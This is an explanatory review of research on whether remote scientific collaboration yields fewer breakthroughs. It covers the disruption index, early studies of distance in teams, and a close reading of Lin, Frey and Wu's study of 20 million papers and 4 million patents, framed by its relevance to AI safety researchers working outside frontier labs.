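# Remote collaboration and scientific breakthroughs: the evidence, and what it predicts for AI safety researchers away from the labs

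## What counts as remote and what counts as a breakthrough

Remote collaboration in science, meaning joint research by people who work in different places, has become ordinary. *Remote Collaboration Fuses Fewer Breakthrough Ideas* (Lin, Frey and Wu, 2022) reports that the average distance between a paper's co-authors grew about tenfold over the past half-century, to nearly 1,000 km. Researchers in the science of science, the quantitative study of how researchers work, can examine whether this has been good for discovery, relying mostly on records of papers, patents, authors and citations. The answer matters to funders deciding where to put an institute, and to anyone who lives far from the centre of a field and hopes to do important work in it. In AI safety, for example, many researchers work outside the frontier labs, the handful of companies that build the most capable AI models.

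More connection should bring more breakthroughs if, as recombinant growth theory holds, new ideas come from combining old ones. Weitzman (1998), in *Recombinant Growth*, compared this to an agricultural research station that cross-pollinates existing plants to get better varieties. The essay *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* starts from 100 ideas, which make 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 different pairs. If one pair in a hundred is useful, the stock grows to about 150 ideas, which make 11,175 pairs. Similar arithmetic applies to people, since each newly reachable researcher is a possible partner for everyone who was reachable before. On this view, email, cheap flights and video calls should have led to many more breakthroughs.

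Several studies report that distant teams produce fewer breakthroughs. Lin and colleagues (*Nature*, 2023) found this for teams that span more than one city. *The Effects of Remote Working on Scientific Collaboration and Impact* (2025) links remote work during the pandemic to wider collaboration and less scientific impact. Such a shortfall is usually called the remote penalty.

This need not refute the theory. Weitzman mainly argued that growth is limited less by our ability to generate new ideas than by our ability to work an abundance of possible ones into usable form. If distance slows that work, better connections could produce many more candidate ideas without producing more finished ones. The prediction of a boom was also less secure than it sounds, because leading models of economic growth mostly leave combination out, as Jones (2022) pointed out in *Recipes and Economic Growth*. But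 the studies do not all define "remote" and "breakthrough" the same way, so we need to understand their definitions before asking whether a penalty exists and why.

### What "remote" covers

In most of the large studies, a remote team is a group of co-authors in two or more places, and an on-site team is a group in one place. A place can be a building, an institution or a city, depending on the study. Lin and colleagues use the city, so a paper by one author at the University of Pittsburgh and another at Carnegie Mellon, also in Pittsburgh, has a collaboration distance of zero. If the second author were at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology instead, the distance would be 916 km. The locations come from the affiliations on the paper, which don't show whether the two Pittsburgh authors ever met. For patents, the locations are the inventors' home addresses, so two engineers who share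 a laboratory bench but live in neighbouring towns count as a remote team.

Researchers can also be remote from a cluster of other organisations. Everyone at a small institute may share one office hundreds of kilometres from anyone else in the field. Under the city definition they are an on-site team, but they miss spillover, which is knowledge that passes between organisations without anyone buying it or formally sharing it. For example, someone may mention a failed method over lunch, or a new hire may bring habits from a previous employer.

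Someone who lives near the office and works from home one day a week looks the same in the publication record as an on-site colleague, because their affiliation hasn't changed. They miss some chance conversations but keep access to colleagues and internal documents, and can go in the next day.

A result about one of these situations may not hold for another. If we were certain that scattered co-authors produce fewer breakthroughs, that would be a reason for a new AI safety institute to put its staff in one office. But we still wouldn't know whether the office had to be near a frontier lab.

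### Ways of counting breakthroughs

The oldest measure of a breakthrough is the citation count. Citations are plentiful and easy to compare within a field, but they measure how much a paper is used, for whatever reason. A standard software package or a good review article can collect thousands of citations without changing the direction of anybody's work.

Prizes come closer to what most people mean by a breakthrough, since experts have judged the work, but there are few of them. In *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, Huang and Xie (2026) drew on six lists of recognised work, including the papers behind Nobel Prizes, Turing Awards (for computer science) and Lasker Awards (for biomedicine). The lists held 1,939 papers, of which 1,469 met the requirements of the analysis, alongside about 47 million ordinary papers. That is enough to check whether another measure picks out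 famous work, but not many for comparing on-site and remote teams within one field and period. A committee may also take decades to recognise a discovery.

A third approach is to look for new vocabulary, on the reasoning that a radical idea usually needs a new name. Lin and colleagues flagged papers that introduced a scientific concept, such as "time-evolving block decimation" (a method in physics), and patents that introduced a new technology code, such as the one for web-crawling techniques. About 0.37% of papers and 3.24% of patents qualify. An advantage of this measure is that it doesn't depend on citations, but it will miss important results that can be stated in existing terms and include some new names for old things.

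Much of the argument over remote teams turns on a fourth measure, the disruption index, or D. Funk and Owen-Smith introduced the underlying index in 2017 to measure technological change, and Wu and colleagues soon adapted it, as *A proposal to improve the calculation of the disruption index* (2024) recounts. The idea is to look at what later authors cite alongside a work. If they cite it and ignore the earlier research it built on, it has in a sense replaced that research. If they cite it together with its sources, it looks more like an addition to them. The formula is

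D = (a − b) / (a + b + c)

where a is the number of later papers that cite the work and none of its references, b is the number that cite the work and at least one of its references, and c is the number that cite at least one of its references but not the work itself. D runs from −1 to 1.

Take a paper with 5 references. Later on, 100 papers cite it, and 30 of those also cite one or more of the five. Another 100 papers cite the references only. Then a = 70, b = 30 and c = 100, and

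D = (70 − 30) / (70 + 30 + 100) = 40 / 200 = 0.20.

Because c appears only in the denominator, it can shrink D but never change its sign. If 900 papers had cited only the references, D would have been 40 / 1,000 = 0.04, even though the people who cited the paper treated it the same way. The formula can be split into two parts to show this. Let d = (a − b) / (a + b), which measures how the paper's own citers treat it, and let R = c / (a + b), which measures how much attention the older works get by comparison. Then D = d / (1 + R). In the example, d is 0.40 and R is 1, which gives 0.20 again. *The Disruption Index Measures Displacement Between a Paper and Its Most Cited Reference* (2025) uses a similar split to argue that the five references do not count equally. One reference usually has far more citations than the rest, so D mostly reflects whether the paper has displaced that one. *Innovation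 by Displacement* (2025) also interprets a high score as meaning that an idea has displaced the dominant idea it started from.

Lin and colleagues calculate that Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA has a D of 0.96, which puts it in the top 1%. The 2001 paper that reported the human genome scores −0.017, which puts it in the bottom 6%, so very few papers score much below zero. The genome paper also shows that a paper can be important without being disruptive. Few biologists would deny that it was a breakthrough, but it extended earlier work, and later authors kept citing that work alongside it.

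Researchers often simplify further and ask only whether D is above zero, as Lin and colleagues do in their main comparisons. The results are then easy to state as the percentage of papers that are disruptive, but the bar is very low. The invented paper above passes, and counts as much as the paper on the structure of DNA. D also varies with a paper's reference count, the number of earlier works it cites. Huang and Xie regard this as a serious fault when the groups being compared cite at different rates.

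### Why distance might matter

One explanation starts from tacit knowledge, know-how that is hard to write down and that people usually learn by working alongside someone who has it. Its opposite is codified knowledge, which is written down well enough for strangers to use.

For the classic study, *The TEA Set* (1974), Collins interviewed physicists at seven British laboratories that had built, or were trying to build, a new type of gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory had announced in 1970. Much had been written about the device, but nobody Collins spoke to had made one work from written sources alone. The laboratories learned through visits, telephone calls and transfers of staff from places that already had the skill. In a *Q&A* with Physics Today (2021), Collins gave an example of what the papers left out. A physicist working from the circuit diagram would naturally stand the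 heavy capacitor on the bench. The lead from there to the top electrode was then too long, so its inductance was too high and the laser would not fire. Anyone who had visited a working laboratory had seen a metal frame holding the capacitor up close to the electrode, and copied it.

Some of the knowledge that visitors failed to pick up in the 1974 study was not tacit. Physicists who felt in competition with their visitors answered questions truthfully but volunteered nothing, which to a visitor can look much like know-how that nobody can put into words. Some tacit knowledge was also passed on by telephone, so the transfer did not always need two people in one room. Knowledge also gets written down over time. A later article on the laser included scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers, though one American group that set out to follow it began by phoning the authors to check the tolerances.

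Lin and colleagues use this distinction to explain the remote penalty. They argue that at the start of a project the idea is vague and hard to articulate, so people need to be together to work it out. Once the idea has taken shape, they can divide the remaining tasks among people anywhere. If that is right, distance should most impair conceiving the research and least impair running experiments or analysing data.

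The other main explanation concerns who works together in the first place. Search costs are the time and effort of finding a collaborator and learning what they know. *A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations*, by Boudreau, Brady and colleagues, lists some of what a researcher would want to know about a possible partner: whether their skills are complementary, what they currently care about, what money and equipment they can bring, when they are free, and whether the two would get on. Little of this is on a website. People tend to learn it in passing from those nearby, and *Engineering serendipity* adds that they are also drawn to others like themselves, so many promising matches never happen.

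Boudreau and colleagues separate forming a collaboration from carrying it out, and the two explanations differ over which stage distance harms. A team that already works well should do worse when its members move to different cities if the problem is tacit knowledge, but not if it is search costs. In that case the loss would be teams that never formed, which publication records don't show. High search costs could even make remote teams look better in those records, because researchers would go to the trouble of a distant partnership only when it looked unusually good.

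Distance may also have a benefit. A weak tie is a link between people who share few contacts. Such links often carry unfamiliar information, because close colleagues have mostly heard the same things already. Collaborators in other cities are more likely to be weak ties. That should help recombinant growth, which depends on combining ideas that have not been combined before.

### Separating distance from everything else

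If a study finds that remote teams produce fewer breakthroughs, the reason may be selection and have nothing to do with distance, because people who work remotely may differ from those who do not. Lin and colleagues themselves raise the possibility that less disruptive scholars end up at more marginal universities, where they have more to gain from partners elsewhere. Projects can differ too. A laboratory with a rare instrument will have co-authors all over the world, many of whom want a routine measurement rather than a breakthrough.

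Fixed effects partly remedy this by comparing the same person or team with itself under different conditions. If a chemist has 20 on-site papers, 5 of them disruptive, and 20 remote papers, 4 of them disruptive, the rates are 25% and 20%. The chemist's talent and training cannot explain the 5-percentage-point gap, since they are the same for both sets of papers. The method in effect averages such gaps over many researchers. Researchers who have only worked one way contribute nothing to the estimate. The method also doesn't account for differences between projects. If the chemist keeps the boldest ideas for on-site colleagues and does routine work with remote ones, the gap will appear even if distance does no harm.

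To get around that, researchers look for a natural experiment, an event outside their control that changes who is near whom, roughly as a random trial would. Building repairs might force a laboratory to move in beside strangers, or an airline might open a cheap route between two university towns. If the reason for the event has no connection with the research, a change in what people then produce is much better evidence about distance than a comparison of teams that chose their own arrangements. But a move between two buildings on one campus is direct evidence only about those laboratories and those few hundred metres, and applying it to colleagues on different continents takes a further argument.

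## Early studies of distance in scientific and technical teams

Before anyone could compare millions of papers, researchers studied distance by observing meetings, surveying project leaders and recording who talked to whom. They measured how often colleagues spoke, how well teams coordinated, how much they produced and how satisfied they were, but hardly any measured breakthroughs. Their work is still useful for understanding how distance might do harm, because they saw things that publication records leave out, such as a team slowly giving up on its video link.

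### Contact inside one building

In *Managing the Flow of Technology* (1977), Thomas Allen compared how often pairs of engineers in research and development laboratories talked about technical matters with how far apart they sat. Regular contact became much less likely over the first few tens of metres. Beyond that, distance made little further difference, and an engineer was not much more likely to talk to someone at the far end of the site than to someone in another building. This pattern became known as the Allen curve. Robert Kraut, Carmen Egido and Jolene Galegher (1990) found that distance also strongly affected which scientists worked together. They argued that being near someone leads to frequent contact, which leads to conversations about work, some of which turn into joint projects.

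*Distance Matters* (Olson and Olson, 2000) took a figure of 30 metres from this research, counting people as working in the same place only if their desks were within about that walking distance of each other. This is far stricter than the city boundary that Lin and colleagues use. If casual contact is what matters, comparisons between cities should understate the benefit of sitting close together, because Allen's evidence suggests that many members of on-site teams may rarely run into each other either.

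The curve doesn't show that moving two people closer would make them collaborate, because managers often seat people beside those they already work with, which would produce the same pattern. The forced moves of laboratories in Paris, discussed later, are better evidence on this point. *Space and Structure* (2026), listed in Duke University's *Scholarly Works* among the articles of the management researcher Jonathon Cummings, notes that organisations commonly put employees in one office to encourage collaboration but often don't get the benefits they wanted.

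### The evidence behind "Distance Matters"

Gary and Judith Olson, psychologists at the University of Michigan, based their paper on more than ten years of field and laboratory studies, many of them their own. They offered their conclusions as hypotheses for others to test.

In some of the fieldwork, the Olsons and their colleagues observed teams at nine corporate sites that each worked together in one large project room. One of the companies measured the output of six such software teams. Per unit of staff time, they produced twice as many function points (a standard measure of how much a program does) as the company average, and they cut the time to market per function point by two thirds. As the Olsons acknowledged, the shared room can't explain all of the gains, because the teams had also learned a new development method, had no other projects, and were at a stage that suited intense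 effort.

The observations suggest how sharing a room helped. People overheard a colleague getting stuck and went over to help. One team covered its walls with 42 flip charts in six weeks, and members could refer to any of them with a glance. In a videotaped design meeting, someone sketched an idea in the air with their hands, and a colleague later referred to it by pointing at that spot.

The laboratory studies were better controlled. More than 70 groups of three people who had worked together before spent an hour and a half designing an automatic post office. Some groups worked face to face, while others worked remotely using a shared text editor and either audio alone or audio with high-quality video. The groups with only audio produced worse designs than the face-to-face groups. The groups with video produced designs as good as those made face to face, but spent more effort clarifying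 what they meant and organising the work. This is fairly encouraging for remote work, but the task was short and the group members already knew each other, whereas a research project may take years and start without a clear problem.

The Olsons' field evidence on remote work came from five corporate sites and two "collaboratories", online projects that let scientists in different places share data and instruments. In three of the major studies, people who tried to work closely with distant colleagues on difficult problems used the technology less and less, and reorganised the work so that they wouldn't need it. One software group, for example, split its design into modules and gave each module to a single site.

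### Four conditions for remote work

The Olsons concluded that remote work has a chance of succeeding when four conditions hold.

The first is common ground, meaning knowledge that people share and know they share. The space physicists in one of the collaboratories had plenty of it, because they all studied the upper atmosphere, shared some techniques for gathering and analysing data, and were used to sitting together in a small building in Greenland discussing events as they unfolded. When they moved these discussions online, the content and style of their conversations stayed much the same. People with less in common need more help from the technology. In one experiment, pairs from different countries, speaking English as a second language, had to reconcile two slightly different maps. The pairs did significantly better with video than with sound alone, whereas earlier studies of people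 with more in common had mostly found that video made no difference to the quality of the work.

Second, the work should be loosely coupled. In tightly coupled work, the parts depend heavily on one another and the task is unfamiliar or ambiguous, so people need frequent, complicated exchanges. Loosely coupled work has fewer dependencies or is more routine. Most projects contain both. Co-authors may plan a paper together, which is tightly coupled, and then draft separate sections. The space physicists did their detailed analysis alone or with local colleagues, and did not depend on each other when they were online.

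The third condition, collaboration readiness, is whether people want to share at all. The Olsons and their colleagues spent several years encouraging laboratory scientists, including AIDS researchers, to exchange ideas and data online. Many of the principal researchers weren't interested because they feared losing control of their data and seeing someone else get the credit for a discovery. But researchers who needed an analysis that only one other laboratory could do were eager to take part, and so were clinicians who needed large numbers of patients for their trials.

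Technology readiness, the last of the four, means having the equipment and habits that a tool requires. The space physicists were only partly fluent in email when their project began. Over seven years and about ten redesigns, they moved on to three-dimensional data displays and virtual rooms. The Olsons doubted that the same scientists would have accepted the final version at the start.

Hard work is easier to do remotely when people share plenty of common ground, or at least it can be. At one telecommunications company, more than 1,000 engineers at four main sites successfully maintained and extended a program with millions of lines of code. Software design is often tightly coupled, but this program had kept roughly the same structure for over a decade, and everyone knew who was responsible for each part. Newcomers needed about two years to learn what the others knew. A team starting a new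 line of research has no such structure, so on this account it should find distance harder.

### What better technology would and would not fix

The Olsons expected faster networks to remove audio and video delays, which disrupt a conversation once they pass about half a second. They also expected life-size images of remote colleagues, some eye contact, and better ways to point at a shared object.

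They did not expect technology to remove differences in time zone, culture and local circumstances. During one video conference, people in London waited through 45 minutes of a one-hour meeting without knowing that a snowstorm had delayed their colleagues in Chicago. A text message would solve that today, but someone would still have to think of sending it. At a car company, engineers rushed to settle questions while France and the United States were both at work, and then had to wait for the next overlap. On the last working day of a French engineer whom the company had forced to retire, its American staff left a video call as soon as they had finished the agenda. The German team stayed on for another 15 minutes to wish him well.

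The effect of distance on trust was less settled. In an experiment by Elena Rocco (1998), people played a game in which each could gain by betraying the group. Those who discussed their strategy face to face came to cooperate, while those who discussed it only by text chat increasingly acted in their own interest. This shift was smaller when the players had met in person beforehand. This is early evidence for temporary co-location, which means bringing distant researchers together for days or weeks through visits, workshops or conferences. The Olsons did not know whether a first meeting by video would work as well.

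### Research projects that span universities

The Olsons' evidence came largely from companies. In *Coordination and Success in Multidisciplinary Scientific Collaborations* (2003), Cummings and Sara Kiesler examined a larger number of academic projects, 62 in all, that the US National Science Foundation had funded in 1998 and 1999. They published a journal version in 2005. The foundation had invited researchers from all 71 projects in the programme to a workshop. According to the foundation's *Taking Stock of the KDI*, the successes they described fell into four groups: new ideas, new tools, student training and outreach. Cummings then surveyed the grant holders.

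Projects with lead researchers from more disciplines coordinated about as well as the others and reported as many positive outcomes. Projects with lead researchers at more universities coordinated significantly less well and reported fewer positive outcomes. This suggests that mixing people with different training does not by itself explain why multi-university projects struggle.

A much larger second study, *Coordination costs and project outcomes in multi-university collaborations* (Cummings and Kiesler, 2007), covered 491 projects. Those that did more to coordinate, especially by dividing up responsibilities and passing knowledge between investigators, had better outcomes. Projects with more universities coordinated less and had worse outcomes. Lecture slides summarizing the study, *Collaboration on the Web* (Klemmer, 2009), mark the shortfall in outcomes as clearest for new knowledge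 and training, borderline for tools, and not significant for outreach.

Cummings and Kiesler then used mediation analysis to test whether the lack of coordination explained the shortfall. Suppose single-university projects report 10 achievements on average and multi-university projects report 8. If the gap almost disappears when we compare only projects that coordinate equally well, poor coordination can account for it, but if the gap stays at 2, something else must be responsible. In the real data, insufficient coordination explained the link between more universities and worse outcomes.

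This suggests that much of the penalty might be avoidable. In the earlier study, bringing researchers together in person, for instance at a project workshop, somewhat reduced the harm. But the analysis cannot establish causation. A project that is going badly may stop holding meetings, so weak coordination may partly result from failure. Investigators also supplied the data themselves, through questionnaires about their own projects, and someone who is disappointed with a project may rate everything about it lower.

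It is also unclear whether distance was the problem. In *Collaborative Dynamics of Distributed Science Teams*, Cummings (2010) separated the problems caused by distance, such as less informal communication and more delays, from those caused by differences between institutions. Even universities across the street from each other may have different teaching calendars, ethics procedures, patent agreements and promotion criteria. Cummings and Kiesler would classify a project between the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon as multi-university, while Lin and colleagues would classify its team as on-site.

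Distance and time zones seem to be associated with slower coordination. The National Research Council's *Enhancing the Effectiveness of Team Science* (2015) describes a study of 120 complex software and hardware projects, in which working across cities and working across time zones were each associated with more coordination delay. This meant that colleagues took a long time to reply, often had to ask for clarification, and had to redo work.

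These studies provide little evidence about breakthroughs. The university studies included "new ideas" as an outcome, but investigators reported their own results, and an ordinary finding counts as a new idea. The National Science Foundation warned that the consequences of innovative research may not be known for years. A project could also coordinate badly, train few students and still make one important discovery.

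### Later tests of the framework

The Olsons returned to the subject in their book *Working Together Apart* (2014). They kept the original conditions largely unchanged and added project management as another. They still thought that remote colleagues lacked important information about each other. In the chapter *The Nature of the Work* (Olson and Olson, 2014), they observed that very few people had technology that conveyed everything they needed, from an approaching storm to the personal details that help people trust one another. The National Research Council drew on the book when it advised distributed teams to agree on vocabulary and working habits at the start. This isn't independent support for the framework, since Judith Olson took part in the council's report, as the publication list in Olson's *Virtual teams* shows.

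A more serious challenge came from a Danish paper, *Does distance still matter?* (Bjørn, Esbensen and colleagues, 2014). It compared four studies in which researchers observed and interviewed software development teams spread across countries including Denmark, India and the Philippines. Two of the studies lasted three years. Common ground and willingness to collaborate still caused difficulties, but technology readiness, in the Olsons' sense, did not. The developers were comfortable with their tools and said they had plenty, although they still lost time to unreliable connections and setting up video rooms.

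In all four cases, collaboration worked best when the work was closely coupled, the opposite of what the Olsons had advised. Bjørn's explanation, in *New Fundamentals for CSCW Research* (2016), was that "software developers are lazy." Contacting a distant colleague takes effort, so people avoid it if they can do the job alone. When they can't finish a task without that colleague, they make the effort and end up talking often.

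*Persistent Discontinuities in Global Software Development Teams* (Jensen, 2014) followed one of these cases, a Danish-Philippine project, in more detail. People kept leaving, so the team could never rely on settled shared habits. Over three years, its members moved towards closely coupled work and reached what they considered their best collaboration so far. During the same period, the two offices took on joint financial responsibility, and flexible travel policies helped. Jensen concluded that the organisational changes would not have been enough without the closer coupling, but their effects can't be separated in a single project.

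The Danish findings are weaker evidence against the Olsons than they first appear, because all the teams were remote. The studies show which remote arrangements the participants thought worked best, but not whether the same people would have done better in one office. Close coupling also had drawbacks. Some developers in India stayed at work until 10 p.m. five days a week for meetings with American clients, and said they preferred the older method of working through a project in planned stages.

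The two sides may also mean different things by coupling. The Olsons' definition combines dependence on colleagues with ambiguity about what to do. Bjørn and colleagues emphasise dependence, and several of their teams were adopting methods with short work cycles and daily meetings, which probably made each person's next task fairly clear. Dependence may help remote teams by making them talk, while ambiguity may hurt them. That would fit Lin and colleagues' view that distance does the most harm while an idea is still vague. We would then expect remote teams to divide their roles differently from teams that work in one place.

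## On-site and remote teams across 20 million papers and 4 million patents

Lin, Frey and Wu tested that expectation in a much larger study, published in *Nature* in November 2023. They asked whether teams spread across cities produce disruptive work less often than teams in one city, and whether people do different jobs when their collaborators are far away. They used records of 20.1 million papers from 1960 to 2020 and 4.1 million US patent applications from 1976 to 2020. They were a remote team by their own definition, with two members in Pittsburgh and one in Oxford, and according to their contribution statement, all three conceived the study.

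### How they built the sample

The papers came from Microsoft Academic Graph, a database that links publications to their authors and institutions. Lin and colleagues started with its 87 million journal articles and kept the 58 million that had at least two authors. Of these, 22 million gave an affiliation for every author. To be sure of each person's location, they dropped papers on which any author listed more than one affiliation, which left 20 million. They assigned the authors to 3,562 cities. On-site teams, with everyone in one city, wrote 68% of the papers. Counting teams as on-site when their cities were up to 10 km apart made no difference to the main pattern.

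The locations seem to be accurate. Two people manually checked 131 links between authors and places and found one mistake, which put an author at the wrong branch of the right institution.

The exclusions are a bigger limitation. Lin and colleagues left out 4.8 million conference papers because citation practices there might differ, so the results are weaker evidence about computer science, where researchers often publish their best work at conferences. They also left out people working alone. Their affiliation rule removed papers by anyone with a joint or visiting post, who may be especially good at keeping a distant collaboration going. More than half of the multi-author articles were dropped because an affiliation was missing, and we don't know whether remote teams did any worse among those.

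The patents are a poorer test of distance than the papers because their locations are the inventors' home addresses. Only 25% of the patents were counted as coming from on-site teams, but in 70% of the remote teams the inventors lived no more than 200 km apart on average, and many of them probably commuted to the same laboratory.

### The gap before any adjustment

The share of papers with a disruption index above zero was 28% for on-site teams and 22% for teams whose members were on average more than 600 km apart. For patents, the shares were 67% and 55%. These figures cover the 14.5 million papers and 3.4 million patents that had a score, since the index isn't meaningful for a work that nobody has cited.

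The share of disruptive papers fell by 6 percentage points, which is 21% of the original 28%. News reports described this result in ways that are easy to misread. *Disruptive Discoveries More Likely between Scientists Who Meet Face to Face* (Wright, 2023) reported a 6% drop in the disruption score for papers, while Scientific American's *Collaborating in Person May Spark More Innovative Research* said the probability of being disruptive fell by roughly a quarter.

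Time zones account for only part of the fall. For remote teams within a single time zone, the share was 24% for papers and 61% for patents, so most of the drop in papers occurs without any time difference. That is consistent with the loss of face-to-face contact causing some of the harm. The effect also differs by field. According to Physics World's *Get offline and meet in person to make breakthroughs, claims study*, physics papers by teams with members more than 600 km apart were about 37% less likely to be disruptive than those by on-site teams, and physics patents about 13% less likely.

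### What remains after controls

Remote teams differ from on-site teams in many ways besides distance, and some of these differences would lower their disruption index even if distance had no effect. Lin and colleagues therefore ran a series of regressions, adding more controls each time. A control allows a comparison between teams that are alike in some respect, such as size. The table gives the remote penalty in each regression, which is how many percentage points remote teams fall below on-site teams. "Remote" means any team spread over more than one city, however close the cities are.

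| What the model controls for | Papers | Patents |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.8 | 7.5 |
| Team size | 3.8 | 7.1 |
| Also whether the work dates from after 2000 | 2.6 | 7.6 |
| Also field | 2.6 | 5.8 |
| Also author fixed effects | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Also career age, mix of disciplines and weak ties | 0.9 | 0.8 |

Without controls, about 275 of every 1,000 papers by on-site teams are disruptive, compared with about 227 of every 1,000 by remote teams. With all the controls, the gap shrinks from about 48 papers per 1,000 to about 9. For patents, it shrinks from about 75 per 1,000 to about 8.

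Controlling for team size and publication date removes almost half of the gap for papers. Remote teams are larger, and larger teams score lower. Over the period, the average remote team grew from 2.6 to 5.2 authors, while the average on-site team grew from 2.6 to 4.3. Remote papers are also more common in the later period, and disruptive papers have become rarer over time. In the first model that includes the date, papers from after 2000 are 10 percentage points less likely to be disruptive than earlier ones.

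For patents, adding author fixed effects, which compare each person with themselves, cuts the remaining penalty from 5.8 points to 0.5. More than 90% of that remaining gap therefore seems to reflect which inventors work in remote teams. For papers, the penalty falls from 2.6 points to 1.5.

The last row is harder to interpret. To measure disciplines and weak ties, Lin and colleagues included only scientists with at least three papers, more than half of them in one field. This reduced the number of records, each linking one author to one paper, from 45.1 million to 13.6 million, so some of the change from 1.5 to 0.9 may come from studying different people.

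The final controls also remove some of the benefit of working remotely from the estimate. Remote teams mixed disciplines more often than on-site teams (36% against 29%) and were more likely to include a weak tie (94% against 82%). In the model, mixing disciplines is associated with a 1.1-point higher chance of being disruptive, and having a weak tie with a 0.6-point higher one. Someone deciding whether to work with a distant partner would want to count these advantages, though they would reduce the average penalty by only about 0.1 points. Controlling for team size, on the other hand, could hide part of the harm if working remotely leads people to assemble bigger teams and bigger teams are less disruptive.

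Lin and colleagues also estimated the gap between on-site teams and those more than 600 km apart with all controls included. The predicted share of disruptive papers falls from 20.4% to 19.5%, a relative drop of 4.4%. For patents, it falls from 58.2% to 56.5%, a relative drop of 2.9%. These estimates are the fairest comparison with the original fall from 28% to 22%, and they show a much smaller drop.

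Chance is very unlikely to explain a gap of 0.9 points in a sample this large, since the standard error is about 0.03 points. But a large sample doesn't remove bias. If remote projects differ from on-site ones in some way that the controls miss, the estimate will mix the effect of that difference with the effect of working remotely.

### Changes over time

Better communication technology might have reduced the penalty, so Lin and colleagues estimated it separately for the years up to 2000 and the years after. For papers, it fell from 1.3 percentage points to 0.8. For patents, it rose from 0.6 to 0.9, but the estimates are uncertain enough that the rise could easily be due to chance.

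Raw comparisons seem to show the penalty growing after 2000, but Lin and colleagues attribute this to teams getting larger over the same years. Splitting the data only once, at 2000, could hide a more recent change. The University of Oxford's *Long-distance collaboration makes scientific breakthroughs more likely* describes a related analysis, also from Frey's research programme, in which the penalty reversed after 2010.

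### Other measures of success

Since a paper can pass the test of D above zero with a very modest score, it's worth asking whether the gap depends on that threshold. It doesn't seem to. As distance increased, the average score fell from the 89th percentile of all papers to the 84th, and for patents from the 76th to the 67th. (The averages are this high because a few works with very large scores pull them up.)

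Remote teams also introduced new vocabulary less often. Their papers introduced a new scientific concept 0.32% of the time, against 0.40% for on-site teams, a shortfall of 20%. The difference was much smaller for patents, with 3.22% of remote ones introducing a new technology code against 3.33% of on-site ones. These results are useful support for the disruption finding because a fault in the disruption index can't have caused them. But Lin and colleagues don't report them with controls. The shortfall for papers is about as large as the raw shortfall in disruption, most of which disappeared once they added controls, and we can't tell how much of the shortfall in new concepts would disappear too.

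However, work by more distant co-authors received more citations on average in its first five years. The two results need not conflict, since a paper can be very useful to others without displacing earlier work. But anyone who defines a breakthrough as work that many other researchers use could read the same data as favouring remote teams.

### Who conceives the research

To find out why remote teams might be less disruptive, Lin and colleagues collected 89,575 statements in which authors reported who had done what. The statements appeared in *Nature*, *Science*, *PNAS* and *PLOS ONE* between 2003 and 2020, about two thirds of them in *PLOS ONE*. Software sorted the contributions into conceiving the research, performing experiments, analysing data and writing the paper.

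The data included 21,373 scientists who had worked in both on-site and remote teams. On average, they helped conceive the research in 63% of their on-site papers and 51% of their remote ones. They helped write 60% of the on-site papers and 49% of the remote ones. They performed experiments at nearly the same rate in both, for 42% of on-site papers and 43% of remote ones.

Lin and colleagues summarise this as a move from conceptual work to technical work, and they count data analysis as technical. But the same scientists also did less analysis in remote teams, with participation falling from 58% to 50%. More simply, people did less of almost everything except experiments, as we would expect in larger teams. In regressions that control for team size, field, period and the individual scientist, the drop in conceiving research shrinks from 12 percentage points to 5.4, and the rise in performing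 experiments is 1.6 points. The remaining shift in roles is considerably larger than the controlled penalty in disruption, but less than half the raw shift.

Among 15,294 pairs of scientists who worked together both on-site and remotely, the chance that both helped conceive a paper was 33.5% when they were in the same city and 28.3% when they were not. Among 2,343 groups of three or more, the corresponding chance fell from 21.6% to 17.8%. After controls, the drop for pairs is 2.0 percentage points, so Wu's remark to Wright that someone who moves away goes "from being the brains of the project to being the muscle" is too strong for pairs.

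Moving also often coincides with a change of career stage. A doctoral student who graduates and takes a job elsewhere usually starts their own research programme, and may then help a former supervisor only with a technique they know well. Their role in the supervisor's papers would shrink even if the new job were nearby. The regressions on roles do not control for career age, so they can't separate the effect of career stage from the effect of distance.

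Lin and colleagues also trained a neural network to guess authors' roles on 16.4 million papers without usable statements, from clues such as who was first author and how often each person had been cited. An estimated 48% of authors in on-site teams did conceptual work, compared with 42% in remote teams. When the network assigned someone a role, it was right about 79% of the time. This extends the finding beyond four journals, but only if the clues mean the same thing in both kinds of team, and a first author in a remote team may not have the same job as one in an on-site team.

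It is also unclear how much of the remote penalty the change in roles explains. An early version of the preprint, also by Lin and colleagues, included a regression that controlled for the proportion of authors who conceived the research or wrote the paper. Remote papers still ranked 1.1 percentiles lower on disruption. The median proportion was 0.8 in on-site teams and 0.7 in remote ones, a difference that the model associates with only about 0.2 percentiles of disruption. These are rough figures from a small part of the data, but they suggest that most of the penalty comes from something other than the proportion of authors in these roles.

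### Junior researchers

The change in roles depended heavily on the gap between co-authors' citation counts. In on-site teams, two co-authors had about a 34% chance of both helping to conceive the research, however large the gap. In remote teams, the chance was 33% for two co-authors with equally many citations but 23% when one had 10,000 times as many as the other.

Distance therefore made a large difference when one author was famous and the other was unknown, but almost none when they were equals. Lin and colleagues conclude that on-site teams help new researchers get into conceptual work, while remote teams tend to give them technical tasks. Erin Leahey, a sociologist who studies specialisation and collaboration, called the finding "powerful and timely" in Scientific American.

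Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the steady 34% in on-site teams may partly reflect relationships between students and their advisers. In one city, an author with few citations and an author with many are often a student and a supervisor who planned the project together. In a remote team, they may be a student and the head of a different laboratory who have barely spoken. Comparing on-site and remote teams therefore captures differences in supervision as well as distance. To isolate the effect of distance, we would need to compare students who live near their supervisors with students who don't.

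This may still be the study's most practical result, because senior researchers can reduce the disadvantage for inexperienced people by including distant junior colleagues in the first discussions. Yiling Lin made much the same recommendation to Physics World, arguing that including them gives the project more brainpower and helps train the next generation.

### How the preprint differed

The main results hardly changed between the preprint and the manuscript that *Nature* accepted. The preprint already included the falls from 28% to 22% and from 67% to 55%, and the October 2023 version has the same regression estimates. A few of the role figures moved by a percentage point. For example, the share of authors doing conceptual work in on-site teams went from 49% to 48%.

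In an early version of the preprint, Lin and colleagues reported the raw gap and said it held up after controls, but they didn't say in the main text how small it became. In the accepted manuscript, they give the 3% to 4% relative penalty straight after the raw figures.

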